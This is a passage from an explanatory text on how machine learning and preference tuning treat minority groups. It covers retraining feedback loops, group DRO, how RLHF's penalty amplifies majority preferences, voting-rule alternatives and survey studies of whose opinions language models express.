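| Everyone available | 156,532 | 76.7% | 29.7 points |
| Proportional sample | 31,306 | 76.7% | 31.6 points |
| Coverage sample | 31,306 | 75.6% | 25.0 points |

As in the example with one number, five times as much data in the same proportions made no clear difference. The coverage sample narrowed the gap but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The published figures do not show whether the gap narrowed because the model improved for one group or because it got worse for the other.

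The models had each person's race as an input, but a large gap remained. This may be because they were simple linear models. Such a model can use race to raise or lower a whole group's scores, but not to change how much another input, such as age, affects those scores.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard repeated the comparison with models trained on data from people in Massachusetts. Models trained on the coverage sample did worse in Massachusetts and in similar states such as Connecticut and New Jersey, but better on average across the country. Their coverage method favours people whose recorded traits are unusual, so it would not help a small group whose members look typical on every trait in the dataset.

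### When poorly served users leave

Many developers retrain their models on data from users. Hashimoto and colleagues showed how this can turn a high error for a small group into a shortage of data about it. In their model, a group's size changes in each round as follows:

next round's users = current users × share who stay + new users

The share of a group's users who stay falls as the group's error rises. In the example with one adjustable number, suppose group A has 900 users and group B has 100. If 90 per cent of group A and half of group B stay, and nobody new joins, group B shrinks from 10 to 5.8 per cent of users. Retraining then moves x from 1 to 0.58. Group A's error falls from 1 to 0.3, while group B's rises from 81 to 89, so even more of group B's members may leave.

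A small group can form even when the groups start out equal. In one simulation, a model initially had similar, high accuracy for two groups of equal size. By chance, slightly more members of one group left, and retraining then favoured the other. After 500 rounds, almost nobody remained from the group that had initially lost more members.

A developer might not notice this by checking whether the data match the users. The two would match in every round, because the people who left are no longer users. The developer would have to compare the data with the people the product was meant to serve.

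The evidence that real users behave this way is weaker. Hashimoto and colleagues asked crowdworkers to retype tweets using an autocomplete system and then say whether they would keep using it. Some workers were given tweets in African American English and others tweets in the English associated with White Americans. The researchers used the answers to simulate how many users would stay over time. When they replaced average-error training with a method that gives more weight to high errors, the simulated share of the minority who stayed rose from 0.7 to 0.85, while the other group's fell slightly. But the workers did not necessarily speak the dialect they typed, and people who say they would stop using a system may not actually stop.

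*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) extends this kind of model to decisions under various fairness rules. Applying such a rule separately in each round satisfies it only for that round, and the groups' shares can still change afterwards. A separate feedback loop can arise when model-written text enters later training data.

### Training for the worst-served group

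A developer can minimise the error of whichever group has the highest error, instead of the average error. This method is called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) give each group a weight. During training, their software raises the weights of groups with high error and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. Examples from groups with larger weights change the model more. This adds less than 5 per cent to computing time.

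When the model has one adjustable number, group DRO sets it to 5, as equal weights do. The two methods can differ if one group is harder to predict. Suppose group B's members disagree, which adds 20 to their error whatever the model predicts. Equal weights still give 5, with errors of 25 for group A and 45 for group B. Group DRO gives 6, with an error of 36 for each. Group A's error rises from 25 to 36 because of disagreement within group B that no single number could resolve.

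Sagawa and colleagues compared three kinds of training on three tasks. The first was to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men made up only 1,387 of the 162,770 training examples. The second was to tell waterbirds from landbirds when some birds appeared against an unusual background. The third was to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each cell gives the average accuracy, followed by the accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy.

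| Task | Average error | Groups sampled equally often | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour | 94.9%, 47.8% | 92.9%, 83.3% | 92.9%, 88.9% |
| Birds | 97.0%, 63.7% | 95.1%, 88.0% | 93.5%, 91.4% |
| Sentences | 82.8%, 66.4% | 81.2%, 64.8% | 81.4%, 77.7% |

Group DRO raised accuracy for the worst-served group by 11 to 41 percentage points and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Oversampling repeats a small group's few examples, which gives the group more weight but adds no new information about its members. It worked nearly as well as group DRO on the images but failed on the sentences, where Sagawa and colleagues suggest that the model fitted the rare group too closely at the expense of the others.

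Group DRO can run into the same trouble, because a large network can memorise its whole training set. Every group's training error is then close to zero, which leaves almost no error to correct. In the hair-colour task, networks that had memorised the photographs classified 41.1 per cent of the worst-served group correctly under either method. Group DRO helped there only when the researchers limited memorisation, for instance by stopping training early.

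Small samples remain a problem even then. On the bird task, the smallest group had 56 training examples, and its accuracy was 15.4 points lower on new images than on training images. For the largest group, the difference was 1.0 point. Adding an allowance for small groups, proportional to 1/√n for a group with n examples, raised the worst-served group's accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 96.6 to 93.7 per cent.

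Another drawback is that the developer has to know which group each training example belongs to, and most web text has no such information. The method Hashimoto and colleagues tested on autocomplete avoids this by giving more weight to any example with a high error. The developer has to assume only a minimum size for the smallest group. But mislabelled examples also have high errors, and text planted to sabotage the model may too. The method can give these more weight along with the minority's examples, for much the same reason that filters for careless raters can remove honest dissent.

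Researchers have recently adapted group DRO to language models, but their groups are often not groups of people. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups prompts by difficulty so that common or easy prompts do not dominate training. *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (2026) groups training examples by data source and adjusts as the worst source changes. If a small community's writing is scattered across many sources and difficulty levels, neither grouping would single it out.

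Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, group users by their preferences instead. In a common training method, a model writes several answers to a prompt and learns from how each answer's score compares with the others' scores. The researchers argue that this favours the dominant preference, so they compare each score with past scores for the same preference group. In a test where a model had to choose which of four films a user would watch next, accuracy rose from 63.79 to 65.77 per cent. The method does not require demographic labels, but the developer still has to sort users into groups. In this test, the researchers did so by clustering user profiles.

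## How preference tuning can enlarge a majority

After pretraining, a language model may give a minority's answer roughly as often as that answer appeared in the text. If 70 per cent of raters prefer a different answer, preference tuning with common settings can make the model give the preferred answer more than 99.9 per cent of the time. This can happen even if the raters match the population exactly.

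### From comparisons to scores

The best-known form of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because it could otherwise drift towards strange text that the reward model overrates.

To learn the scores from raters' choices between two answers, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

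P = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

Suppose a user asks for a film recommendation, and raters compare an answer suggesting a comedy with one suggesting a horror film. If 70 per cent prefer the comedy, the two answers' best-fitting scores differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

### Noise and lasting disagreement

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that everyone shares the same scores and that choices differ only because of random error. A 70 to 30 split could fit this assumption if every rater leaned slightly towards comedies and chose them seven times out of ten. It could also come from a population in which 70 per cent always choose the comedy and 30 per cent always choose the horror film. The reward model would learn the same scores in either case, but always suggesting a comedy would suit everybody fairly well in the first population and disappoint the same 30 per cent every time in the second.

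*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that applies voting theory to preference tuning. According to the survey, standard methods treat raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around one correct answer. This has worked well on tasks where raters largely agree. Where they don't, a single comparison per rater cannot distinguish a group that is indifferent from one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons per rater can be enough to tell them apart, under mild assumptions about how preferences vary. The time a rater takes to choose may also indicate how strong the preference is.

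According to Halpern and colleagues, the developers of many prominent systems replace the raters' choices on each pair of responses with the majority's choice before training the reward model. A 70 to 30 split then becomes 100 to 0. No finite difference between the two responses' scores fits a 100 to 0 split perfectly, so training keeps pushing the scores apart.

With more than two answers, pooling can rank another answer above the largest group's favourite. Given enough data and a flexible enough reward model, Bradley–Terry scores rank answers as the Borda count voting rule does, by the average share of raters who prefer each answer to a randomly chosen alternative. Suppose 55 per cent of raters rank a comedy first, a drama second and a horror film last, while the other 45 per cent rank the drama first, the horror film second and the comedy last. Everyone prefers the drama to the horror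 film and 45 per cent prefer it to the comedy, an average of 72.5 per cent. The comedy averages 55 per cent, so the drama scores higher even though most raters prefer the comedy. Without the horror film, the comedy would have won, so the result depends partly on which answers raters compare.

### How 70 per cent becomes 99.9 per cent

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, traced the amplification to the quantity that training maximises:

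average score − β × average of ln(tuned probability / starting probability)

The second part is the penalty, and β sets its strength. Let q be the probability that the starting model suggests the comedy rather than the horror film, and let π be the same probability after tuning. Training then maximises

πr₁ + (1 − π)r₂ − β[π ln(π/q) + (1 − π) ln((1 − π)/(1 − q))]

At the maximum, the slope with respect to π is zero, which gives

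ln(π/(1 − π)) = ln(q/(1 − q)) + (r₁ − r₂)/β

If p is the share of raters who prefer the comedy, the Bradley–Terry model makes r₁ − r₂ equal to ln(p/(1 − p)). Substituting this and removing the logarithms gives

π/(1 − π) = q/(1 − q) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

In other words, an answer's tuned probability is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by its preference share raised to the power 1/β.

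If the starting model suggests the comedy 70 per cent of the time and 70 per cent of raters prefer it, the odds are 7 to 3 in both cases. With β = 1, the tuned odds are (7/3)², or 5.44 to 1, which is a probability of 84.5 per cent. The table gives the tuned probability of the comedy for this and other starting points, with 70 per cent of raters preferring it each time.

| β | Starts at 70% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 30% |
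|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.5% | 70.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 92.7% | 84.5% | 70.0% |
| 0.1 | 99.99% | 99.98% | 99.95% |

When β is 1 and the model starts with the majority's preference at 70 per cent, that preference counts twice, once through the starting model and once through the scores. Lowering β to 0.1 makes the raters' preference count ten times, so the starting point has little effect. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises preference shares to a power between 10 and 100.

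Removing the penalty makes the problem worse. The review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that the ideal model would then always give the highest-scoring answer and ignore minority preferences. Xiao and colleagues point out that a 51 to 49 split would be enough to cause this. But a very strong penalty preserves the starting model's biases. If the model initially suggests the comedy only 1 per cent of the time, tuning with β = 1 raises this to just 2.3 per cent, although 70 per cent of raters prefer the comedy.

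### What the formula assumes

The formula describes an ideal end point, because Xiao and colleagues assume that the language model can represent any set of probabilities and that training finds the best one. Developers often stop training early, which reduces the amplification without changing that end point. The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

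The derivation assumes an accurate reward model, so more raters or a better reward model would not prevent the amplification. Real reward models also add errors. They score every answer with one set of parameters, and Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this can make a reward model rank two answers in the wrong order even when every rater agrees on the right order.

Xiao and colleagues also generated pairs of answers from OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, two small language models from Meta. They found that the starting model often made one answer in a pair vastly more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. In such cases the starting model can largely decide the outcome.

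Length may explain part of this. Each token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1, so a long answer is usually far less probable than a short one. A model can also express the same view in many wordings. The experiment therefore shows that one particular text can be vastly more probable than another, but it is weaker evidence that minority opinions disappear.

Enlarging a majority can also be useful. Slocum and colleagues trained on a dataset in which raters disagreed 37 per cent of the time, and other researchers attribute much of that disagreement to random error. If those researchers are right, giving extra weight to the more popular answer removes mistakes, as a majority vote does.

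### Tuning that preserves the split

Xiao and colleagues propose a correction they call preference matching. It replaces the penalty with a bonus for variety, so that training maximises

πr₁ + (1 − π)r₂ − π ln π − (1 − π) ln(1 − π)

The maximum is now at π/(1 − π) = p/(1 − p), so the chance of the comedy is 70 per cent regardless of the starting model. Xiao and colleagues proved that, under the same assumptions, this is the only form of bonus that works, apart from terms that do not affect the result.

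Using the correction directly ruined OPT-1.3B's writing. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable its text is, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard tuning. This probably happened because almost all possible strings of tokens are nonsense. A reward model trained only on sensible answers may not score nonsense low enough, and without the penalty, nothing else keeps the language model from producing it.

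The researchers therefore applied the correction only to answers to which the starting model gave a reasonably high probability, and kept the usual penalty for the rest. They measured the distance between the tuned model's preferences and the reward model's on pairs of answers, where 0 is a perfect match. In their main comparisons, the distance fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. But Llama-2-7B's answers more than doubled in average length, and its output became less varied by the researchers' own measure. The test compared the model with a reward model rather than with people, so it does not show that minority opinions became more common.

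Slocum and colleagues keep the starting model's influence but control variety separately, with a second setting, α. The tuned odds become

(q/(1 − q))^(β/α) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/α)

When α equals β, this is standard tuning. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, a model that starts at 70 per cent ends at 71.7 per cent. However, Slocum and colleagues found that quality declined at high values of α and that intermediate values worked best. In one demonstration, they set α to twice β, which at β = 0.1 would still raise 70 per cent to 99.1 per cent.

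Raising the temperature, which makes less likely tokens more likely, can undo some of the sharpening, but it can also make the text incoherent. Slocum and colleagues asked a tuned model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. At the normal temperature, the doctor was often named Amelia. At 1.4, the stories varied more, but one broke down into fragments of computer code.

### Tuning on a panel that matches the population

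Preserving the raters' split does not help people whose views no rater holds. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tested whether a demographically matched panel of raters would produce a better model. They used PRISM, a dataset in which people from several countries rated AI answers and gave details about themselves. From 1,394 raters, they selected 145 by a lottery like those used for citizens' assemblies, to match US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, each taken separately.

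The researchers used direct preference optimisation to tune Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. This technique learns from comparisons without a separate reward model but has the same ideal solution as the standard method. They tested the models on 75 principles for AI behaviour from an earlier project, in which about 1,000 US adults, broadly representative of the country, had proposed principles and voted on them. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers to each question five times. The table lists the results for the largest models.

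| Rank | Training data | Raters | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matched panel | 145 | 5,737 |
| 2 | PRISM's own representative US subset | 230 | 9,541 |
| 3 | All raters, weighted by their chance of selection for the panel | 1,394 | 57,750 |
| 4 | All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 |
| 5 | No preference tuning | – | – |

The model trained on the matched panel came first under six methods of combining the rankings. All six used the same 15,000 rankings, so their agreement shows only that the result does not depend on the method. In direct comparisons, this model beat the one trained with all raters weighted equally 61.8 per cent of the time. The smaller models finished in the same order.

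This is good evidence that it matters who rates, but weaker evidence that demographics are the reason. Weighting all the raters by their chance of selection is meant to produce, on average, the same demographic mix as the panel, but the model trained that way beat the unweighted one only 52.0 per cent of the time. Some of the panel's advantage may come from the particular 145 people in it, or from repeated training on a smaller set of comparisons. The researchers partly tested the second explanation by training for fewer steps, and the models ranked in the same order. None of the five models was trained on a random panel of 145, which would have been a useful control. Only 56 of the panel's members were in the United States.

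The benchmark also reflects a representative panel's view. Americans chose its principles by voting, so a model that gave only the most popular answers could score very well. The study therefore tests whether a matched panel brings a model closer to the public's collective view, not whether the model protects minorities.

Matching the panel of raters to the population changes the preference share p but not the exponent 1/β. Suppose 55 per cent of the population prefer answer A, but a skewed pool of raters prefers answer B by 55 to 45. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer and β = 0.1, the value in this study, ideal tuning on the skewed pool would make it give A only 12 per cent of the time. Tuning on a matched panel would raise this to 88 per cent. The model would then favour the population's majority answer, but it would give B only 12 per cent of the time, although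 45 per cent of the population prefer it.

### Why one reward cannot suit every group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved that a single reward model cannot serve every group as well as separate reward models for each group. When a developer pools raters, the share who prefer an answer is an average of the groups' shares, weighted by group size. If everyone in a 70 per cent majority prefers a comedy to a horror film and everyone else prefers the horror film, the pooled reward model learns a 70 per cent preference for the comedy, which nobody holds.

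The theorem compares a model tuned on the pooled reward with one tuned for a single group, using that group's own scores. The group's loss is at least

constant × ε × (1 − group's share) / β²

where ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. In a population of two groups, with shares of 80 and 20 per cent, this minimum is four times as large for the smaller group. It is above zero for the larger group too, since the minority pulls the pooled scores away from the majority's.

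The proof assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds within each group, that scores are weighted sums of fixed features of the text, and that both data and training are ideal. It also assumes that the reward model has no information about whose preferences it is scoring. If the prompt reveals the user's group, a single reward model could learn to score answers differently for each group. "Impossible" means only that the loss cannot be zero, and the guaranteed minimum loss may be very small.

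Chakraborty and colleagues also had GPT-4 simulate two groups of raters, trained reward models on the raters' choices, and varied the size of the groups.

| Majority to minority | Majority's choices predicted correctly | Minority's choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the minority's loss occurred between 1:1 and 2:1. With a minority of one in three, the reward model was already slightly worse than chance at predicting the minority's choices. Simulated raters follow their instructions more consistently than people do, so real groups would probably be less sharply divided.

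### Other ways to combine preferences

A developer who does not want to amplify the majority has several alternatives, which can give very different results. Suppose 70 per cent of people like comedies best and horror films least, the other 30 per cent like horror films best and comedies least, and everyone ranks dramas second. Each person's satisfaction is 10 for their favourite kind of film, 6 for a drama and 0 for the kind they like least. The last three columns of the table give average satisfaction.

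| Rule | Comedy, drama, horror | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tuning (even start, β = 0.1) | 99.7%, 0.3%, 0% | 10.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| Maximise the worst-off group's satisfaction | 0%, 100%, 0% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Reproduce the shares of first choices | 70%, 0%, 30% | 7.0 | 3.0 | 5.8 |
| Estimate those shares from comparisons | 54%, 23%, 23% | 6.8 | 3.7 | 5.8 |
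| Separate rewards and separate answers | Each group's favourite | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Always suggesting a drama gives the minority the most it can get without leaving the majority worse off than the minority. Chakraborty and colleagues' method first groups raters by assigning each one to whichever of several reward models best predicts their choices, retraining each reward model on its new group, and repeating. It then trains the language model on the scores of whichever group is currently worst off.

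In one test with simulated raters, this model beat an untuned model 60 per cent of the time according to the minority's preferences, while a model trained on pooled data with a 10:1 majority did so 45 per cent of the time. According to the majority's preferences, the two models beat the untuned model 57.5 and 55 per cent of the time, respectively. The test used only 50 prompts, and GPT-4 judged the answers.

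This rule ignores the size of the groups, so 1 per cent of people can have as much influence as the other 99 per cent. It also requires measuring each group's satisfaction on a scale that means the same for both. Comparisons show that both groups rank dramas second, but not that a drama is worth 6 to them. If it were worth only 4, an even mix of comedies and horror films would do better, giving each group an average of 5.

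In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to make each answer's probability match the share of people who like it best. Comparisons often don't determine the exact share. Those in the example would look the same if nobody liked horror films best and 40 per cent of people ranked the films comedy, drama, horror; 30 per cent comedy, horror, drama; and 30 per cent drama, horror, comedy.

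However, comparisons do limit the share of raters who can like an answer best. If only 30 per cent prefer a drama to a comedy, at most 30 per cent can like that drama best. Kim and colleagues take the lowest share that each answer wins in any comparison, here 0.7 for the comedy and 0.3 for each of the others, and divide it by the total of 1.3. This gives 54, 23 and 23 per cent. With only two answers, the method reproduces the raters' split exactly.

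The proportional method is less successful with the average person. Kim and colleagues used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films to compare each method's choices with films picked at random. People preferred the standard method's choice to the random film 78 per cent of the time, and the proportional method's choice 60 per cent of the time. But the proportional method chose every group's favourite at least 49 per cent as often as the group's share of the population would warrant, whereas at least one group's favourite never appeared under the standard method.

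The guarantee weakens as the number of answers grows. When Kim and colleagues tuned a language model on questions about ten colours, the most under-represented favourite appeared at only 9 per cent of the rate proportional to its support. They also proved that no method can both guarantee every group a share and always choose an answer that beats each alternative by majority vote. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains on the comparisons directly instead of turning them into scores, always chooses such an answer when there is one, so in the example it would suggest only comedies.

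Even exact proportionality gives each group some films suited to the other. The majority, who prefer comedy, get a horror film 30 per cent of the time, and the minority, who prefer horror, get a comedy 70 per cent of the time. Always showing a drama would be twice as good for the minority and only slightly worse for the majority.

**Separate reward models.** A developer can also keep the groups' rewards separate. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes a set of reward models in which the share that scores one answer above another matches the share of raters who chose it, so seven out of ten models would score the comedy above the horror film. The set can be fairly small because the number of models needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is now the error the developer will accept. But the developer still has to decide which answer to give, and averaging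 the models' scores may recreate the problem with pooling.

Separate rewards also help when one group is harder to please. In the method that Wang and colleagues tested on film recommendations, an answer that scores 0.3 counts as average for a minority if that is the minority's typical score, even if the majority's typical score is 0.8.

Everyone in the example can get their favourite answer only if the model answers different people differently, which may not be desirable on every question. The model also has to identify which group each user belongs to. If it assigned one user in five to the wrong group, both groups' satisfaction would average 8, which is better than standard tuning for the minority and worse for the majority.

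## Whose opinions models express, and what raters can choose from

Researchers often give a finished model an opinion poll to find out whose opinions it expresses. Models tend to settle on one answer, as the theory of preference tuning predicts, but not always the majority's. This may be partly because raters can only choose among the answers a developer shows them.

### Measuring the match between a model and a group

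Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, introduced a method that many later studies have adapted. They gave a model 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls, recorded the probability it gave to each option, and left out refusals. They then compared these probabilities with the answers of the US public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people over 65.

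To compare two sets of answers, they numbered a question's N options in order and calculated the Wasserstein distance, W. This is the smallest average number of steps that answers would have to move along the scale to turn one set into the other. The match is the average, over all questions, of

1 − W/(N − 1)

A score of 1 means the two sets of answers are identical. Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale that runs down to "not at all". A model that always answers "a fair amount" is one step away and scores 0.67, while one that always answers "not at all" scores 0.

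The score also falls when a model is more one-sided than the group. If a group splits 60 to 40 between two options, a model that always gives the majority's answer scores 0.6, and one that divides its answers evenly scores 0.9. A model can therefore score well because its answers are spread out, even if it has learned little about what the group thinks.

### What the first survey found

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. All 60 demographic groups were closer in opinion to the US public as a whole than any model was. Most of the models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ from each other on climate change. The table compares an OpenAI model that had only been pretrained with a later one tuned on human feedback.

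| Group | davinci (pretraining only) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The tuned model matched every group in the table less well, and the order of the groups changed. Models with pretraining alone came closest to the opinions of people with moderate politics and lower incomes, while OpenAI's tuned models came closer to those of liberal, richer and more educated people. These people resemble the raters OpenAI described in an earlier paper, who were mostly young and college-educated, although OpenAI has not published who rated its commercial models. None of the nine models matched people over 65 well, and the earlier paper reported almost no raters of that age. The shift may therefore come from unrepresentative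 raters, but the study cannot show what a proportional panel would have produced.

The scores dropped instead because text-davinci-003 gave one option a probability above 99 per cent on most questions. When Santurkar and colleagues compared it with each group's most common answer instead of the group's full range of answers, it closely resembled liberals and moderates. It gave Joe Biden an approval rating of 99 per cent, which they describe as almost a caricature of these groups' views. We would expect this pattern if tuning amplified opinions, but the other eight models did not show it. Even text-davinci-003 matched conservatives best on some topics, such as religion.

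### The opinions that reward models favour

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) applied a similar method to seven openly available reward models. Each model scored every option of a survey question, and Elle converted the scores into percentages using the same kind of formula as the Bradley–Terry model.

How well a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on which model it was. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match with all the raters in PRISM ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. But the ranking of groups from best to worst matched was largely similar across reward models. For the Pew groups, the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67, where 1 would mean the same order. It was 0.91 among income groups and only 0.05 for US citizenship. The best-matched people were Southerners with less formal education, nearly the opposite of the pattern in OpenAI's tuned models.

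The two studies tested different models, so both results could be right. The measure may also contribute to the difference. If a reward model gives all the options similar scores, the percentages come out nearly even, and the best match will be whichever group is most divided. Elle did not train language models on these rewards, so the study does not show how much of the pattern would carry over to a chatbot's answers.

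*Population Fidelity* (2026) describes earlier work that found a less consistent pattern, called "machine bias", in which models misrepresent people but the groups they favour vary by model and topic. In that case, a model's poor match with a minority's opinions on one topic is weak evidence of a poor match on another.

### Why studies disagree

*Missing the Margins* (Sen, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 211 papers available before December 2024 on how well language models represent demographic groups. Of these, 29 per cent concluded that models were representative, 34 per cent that they were partly so, and 32 per cent that they were not. The rest drew no conclusion. Papers with favourable conclusions tended to examine groups less closely.

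| | Papers concluding "yes" | Papers concluding "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no results by group | 30% | 10% |
| Did not list the racial categories they used | 47% | 9% |
| Included a wider range of racial groups | 24% | 42% |
| Included genders other than male and female | 11% | 22% |

(A "wider range" means that a paper included Native Americans or Pacific Islanders, or explicitly studied people beyond the United States.)

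A small group barely affects an overall score, just as it barely affects average error. A paper that reports only the overall score can therefore call a model representative even if the model gets non-binary people's opinions badly wrong. More than a third of the papers never defined the population the model was supposed to represent. Of those, 45 per cent reached a favourable conclusion, compared with one of the nine papers that studied the whole world. Forty-two per cent of all the papers studied the United States.

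The 29 per cent does not estimate how often models match people, because Sen and colleagues also counted a paper as favourable if it reported a successful method for reducing a model's bias. Many of the papers without a defined population reported such a method.

### Opinions that go together

A model can match a population's answers on every question and still combine those answers in ways that people do not. Suppose half of a population supports only policy A and the other half supports only policy B. A model that supports each policy half the time, independently, matches the population on each question, but a quarter of its pairs of answers support both policies and another quarter support neither.

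A model that always gives the majority's answer can also express a set of views that most people don't share. If 60 per cent of people hold the majority view on each of three unrelated questions, only about 22 per cent hold it on all three.

Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested this with 193 questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of people's beliefs. They tried to make Phi-3, a small language model from Microsoft, answer like each of ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives. They either named the group in the prompt or used a version of the model that other researchers had trained on Reddit posts by members of that group.

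For each pair of questions, Williams and colleagues checked whether groups with high average answers to one also had high average answers to the other. They then measured, on a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation, how closely the pattern across all the pairs matched the pattern in the survey. They repeated this for broad topics.

| Source of answers | Pairs of questions | Pairs of topics |
|---|---|---|
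| Model trained on the group's posts | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Model told which group to answer for | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Survey answers shuffled at random | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One half of the survey's respondents against the other | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The trained versions matched the survey better on single questions for eight of the ten groups, but were worse at reproducing how answers to different questions correlated. Neither method came close to matching the survey. The study used only one small model, and because it worked with group averages, it did not test whether any one person's answers would be consistent with each other.

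### Asking a model to answer as a member of a group

A one-sided default answer matters less if users can get another group's view by asking for it. Santurkar and colleagues asked their models to answer 500 contentious questions as members of 22 groups, such as Republicans or Jewish people. They tried three ways of describing the group and counted whichever worked best on each question. Most models matched the groups better when prompted this way, but usually by a similar amount for every group, so the gaps between groups remained. Such prompts had little effect on Elle's reward models, most of which matched a group better without them.

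Naming a group can also make a model's answers too uniform. In Williams and colleagues' test, the model's answers already varied less than the survey responses, and naming a group reduced the variety further, often producing a single stereotyped answer. A user who asks for "the conservative view" may get the majority view among conservatives, with no sign that other conservatives disagree.

More recent results are mixed. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared simulated Korean citizens with a survey of real people. The simulated share of a demographic group that favoured a position was off by 29 percentage points on average. When the survey showed that one group favoured a position more than another, the simulation got the direction right in 49 of 110 comparisons and wrong in 51, with 10 ties. It did no better when the real gap was more than 5 points, with 14 right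 and 19 wrong.

A more detailed description helps only if it fits the people being simulated. Lee and Perelli (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, had models infer profiles from people's public behaviour in other settings. These profiles rarely improved on basic demographic facts, largely because they described a different population from the survey's. When they assigned profiles accurately to the target groups, the match improved substantially. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that this kind of prompting works better when people largely agree, so it may be least reliable where a minority's view differs most.

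Simulated people may also be nicer than real ones. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) describes tests in which models played imaginary survey respondents and rated possible motives. In October 2026, the tests included four Claude models, among them Fable 5.1. If models leave out people's less admirable motives, better demographic descriptions will not restore them.

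### What 15,000 people preferred

A model may express different values when it answers a poll question than when it helps someone write a wedding toast, so Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied everyday requests in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. The team, most of whom worked at Meta, had the polling company YouGov recruit 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each national sample matched the country's adults on age, gender, education and region, and the US sample also matched on race.

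The researchers prepared 60 prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom", with four short answers to each. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. For the other three, they had the same model write answers from different perspectives, then picked two that expressed opposing values and one that was balanced. Each participant saw 20 of the prompts and chose a favourite answer to each.

About 70 per cent of the prompts concerned two dimensions of values that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had found in the World Values Survey:

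- **Traditional or secular-rational.** Traditional values emphasise religion, family, authority and national pride. Secular-rational values put more weight on reason and individual choice.
- **Survival or self-expression.** Survival values emphasise economic and physical security. Self-expression values emphasise things like tolerance, the environment and a say in decisions.

To someone grieving, for example, a traditional answer might offer the comfort of faith, while a secular one might say that healing takes time.

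Zhang and colleagues scored each choice 0 for traditional or survival values, 0.5 for balance and 1 for secular-rational or self-expression values, then averaged each person's scores on each dimension. In every country, the scores centred on balance, with many people on either side. The countries hardly differed, so a panel that matched the world's population by nationality would not necessarily capture the differences between people within each country.

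The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared each answer with the balanced one. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards both secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41 per cent of people matched or exceeded the models' lowest scores on both dimensions. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers.

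The judge agreed with the researchers' own labels 80 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the language and dimension. That is probably accurate enough to detect a strong lean shared by 21 models, but not small differences between them.

The 41 per cent figure is also rough because each person's score is based on few choices. A participant saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, and the main analysis excluded choices of the default answer. For a typical American, that would leave only five or six choices across both dimensions, so chance alone would spread people's scores widely. The models' scores are steadier because they average over all the prompts.

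### Whether the default is the majority's view

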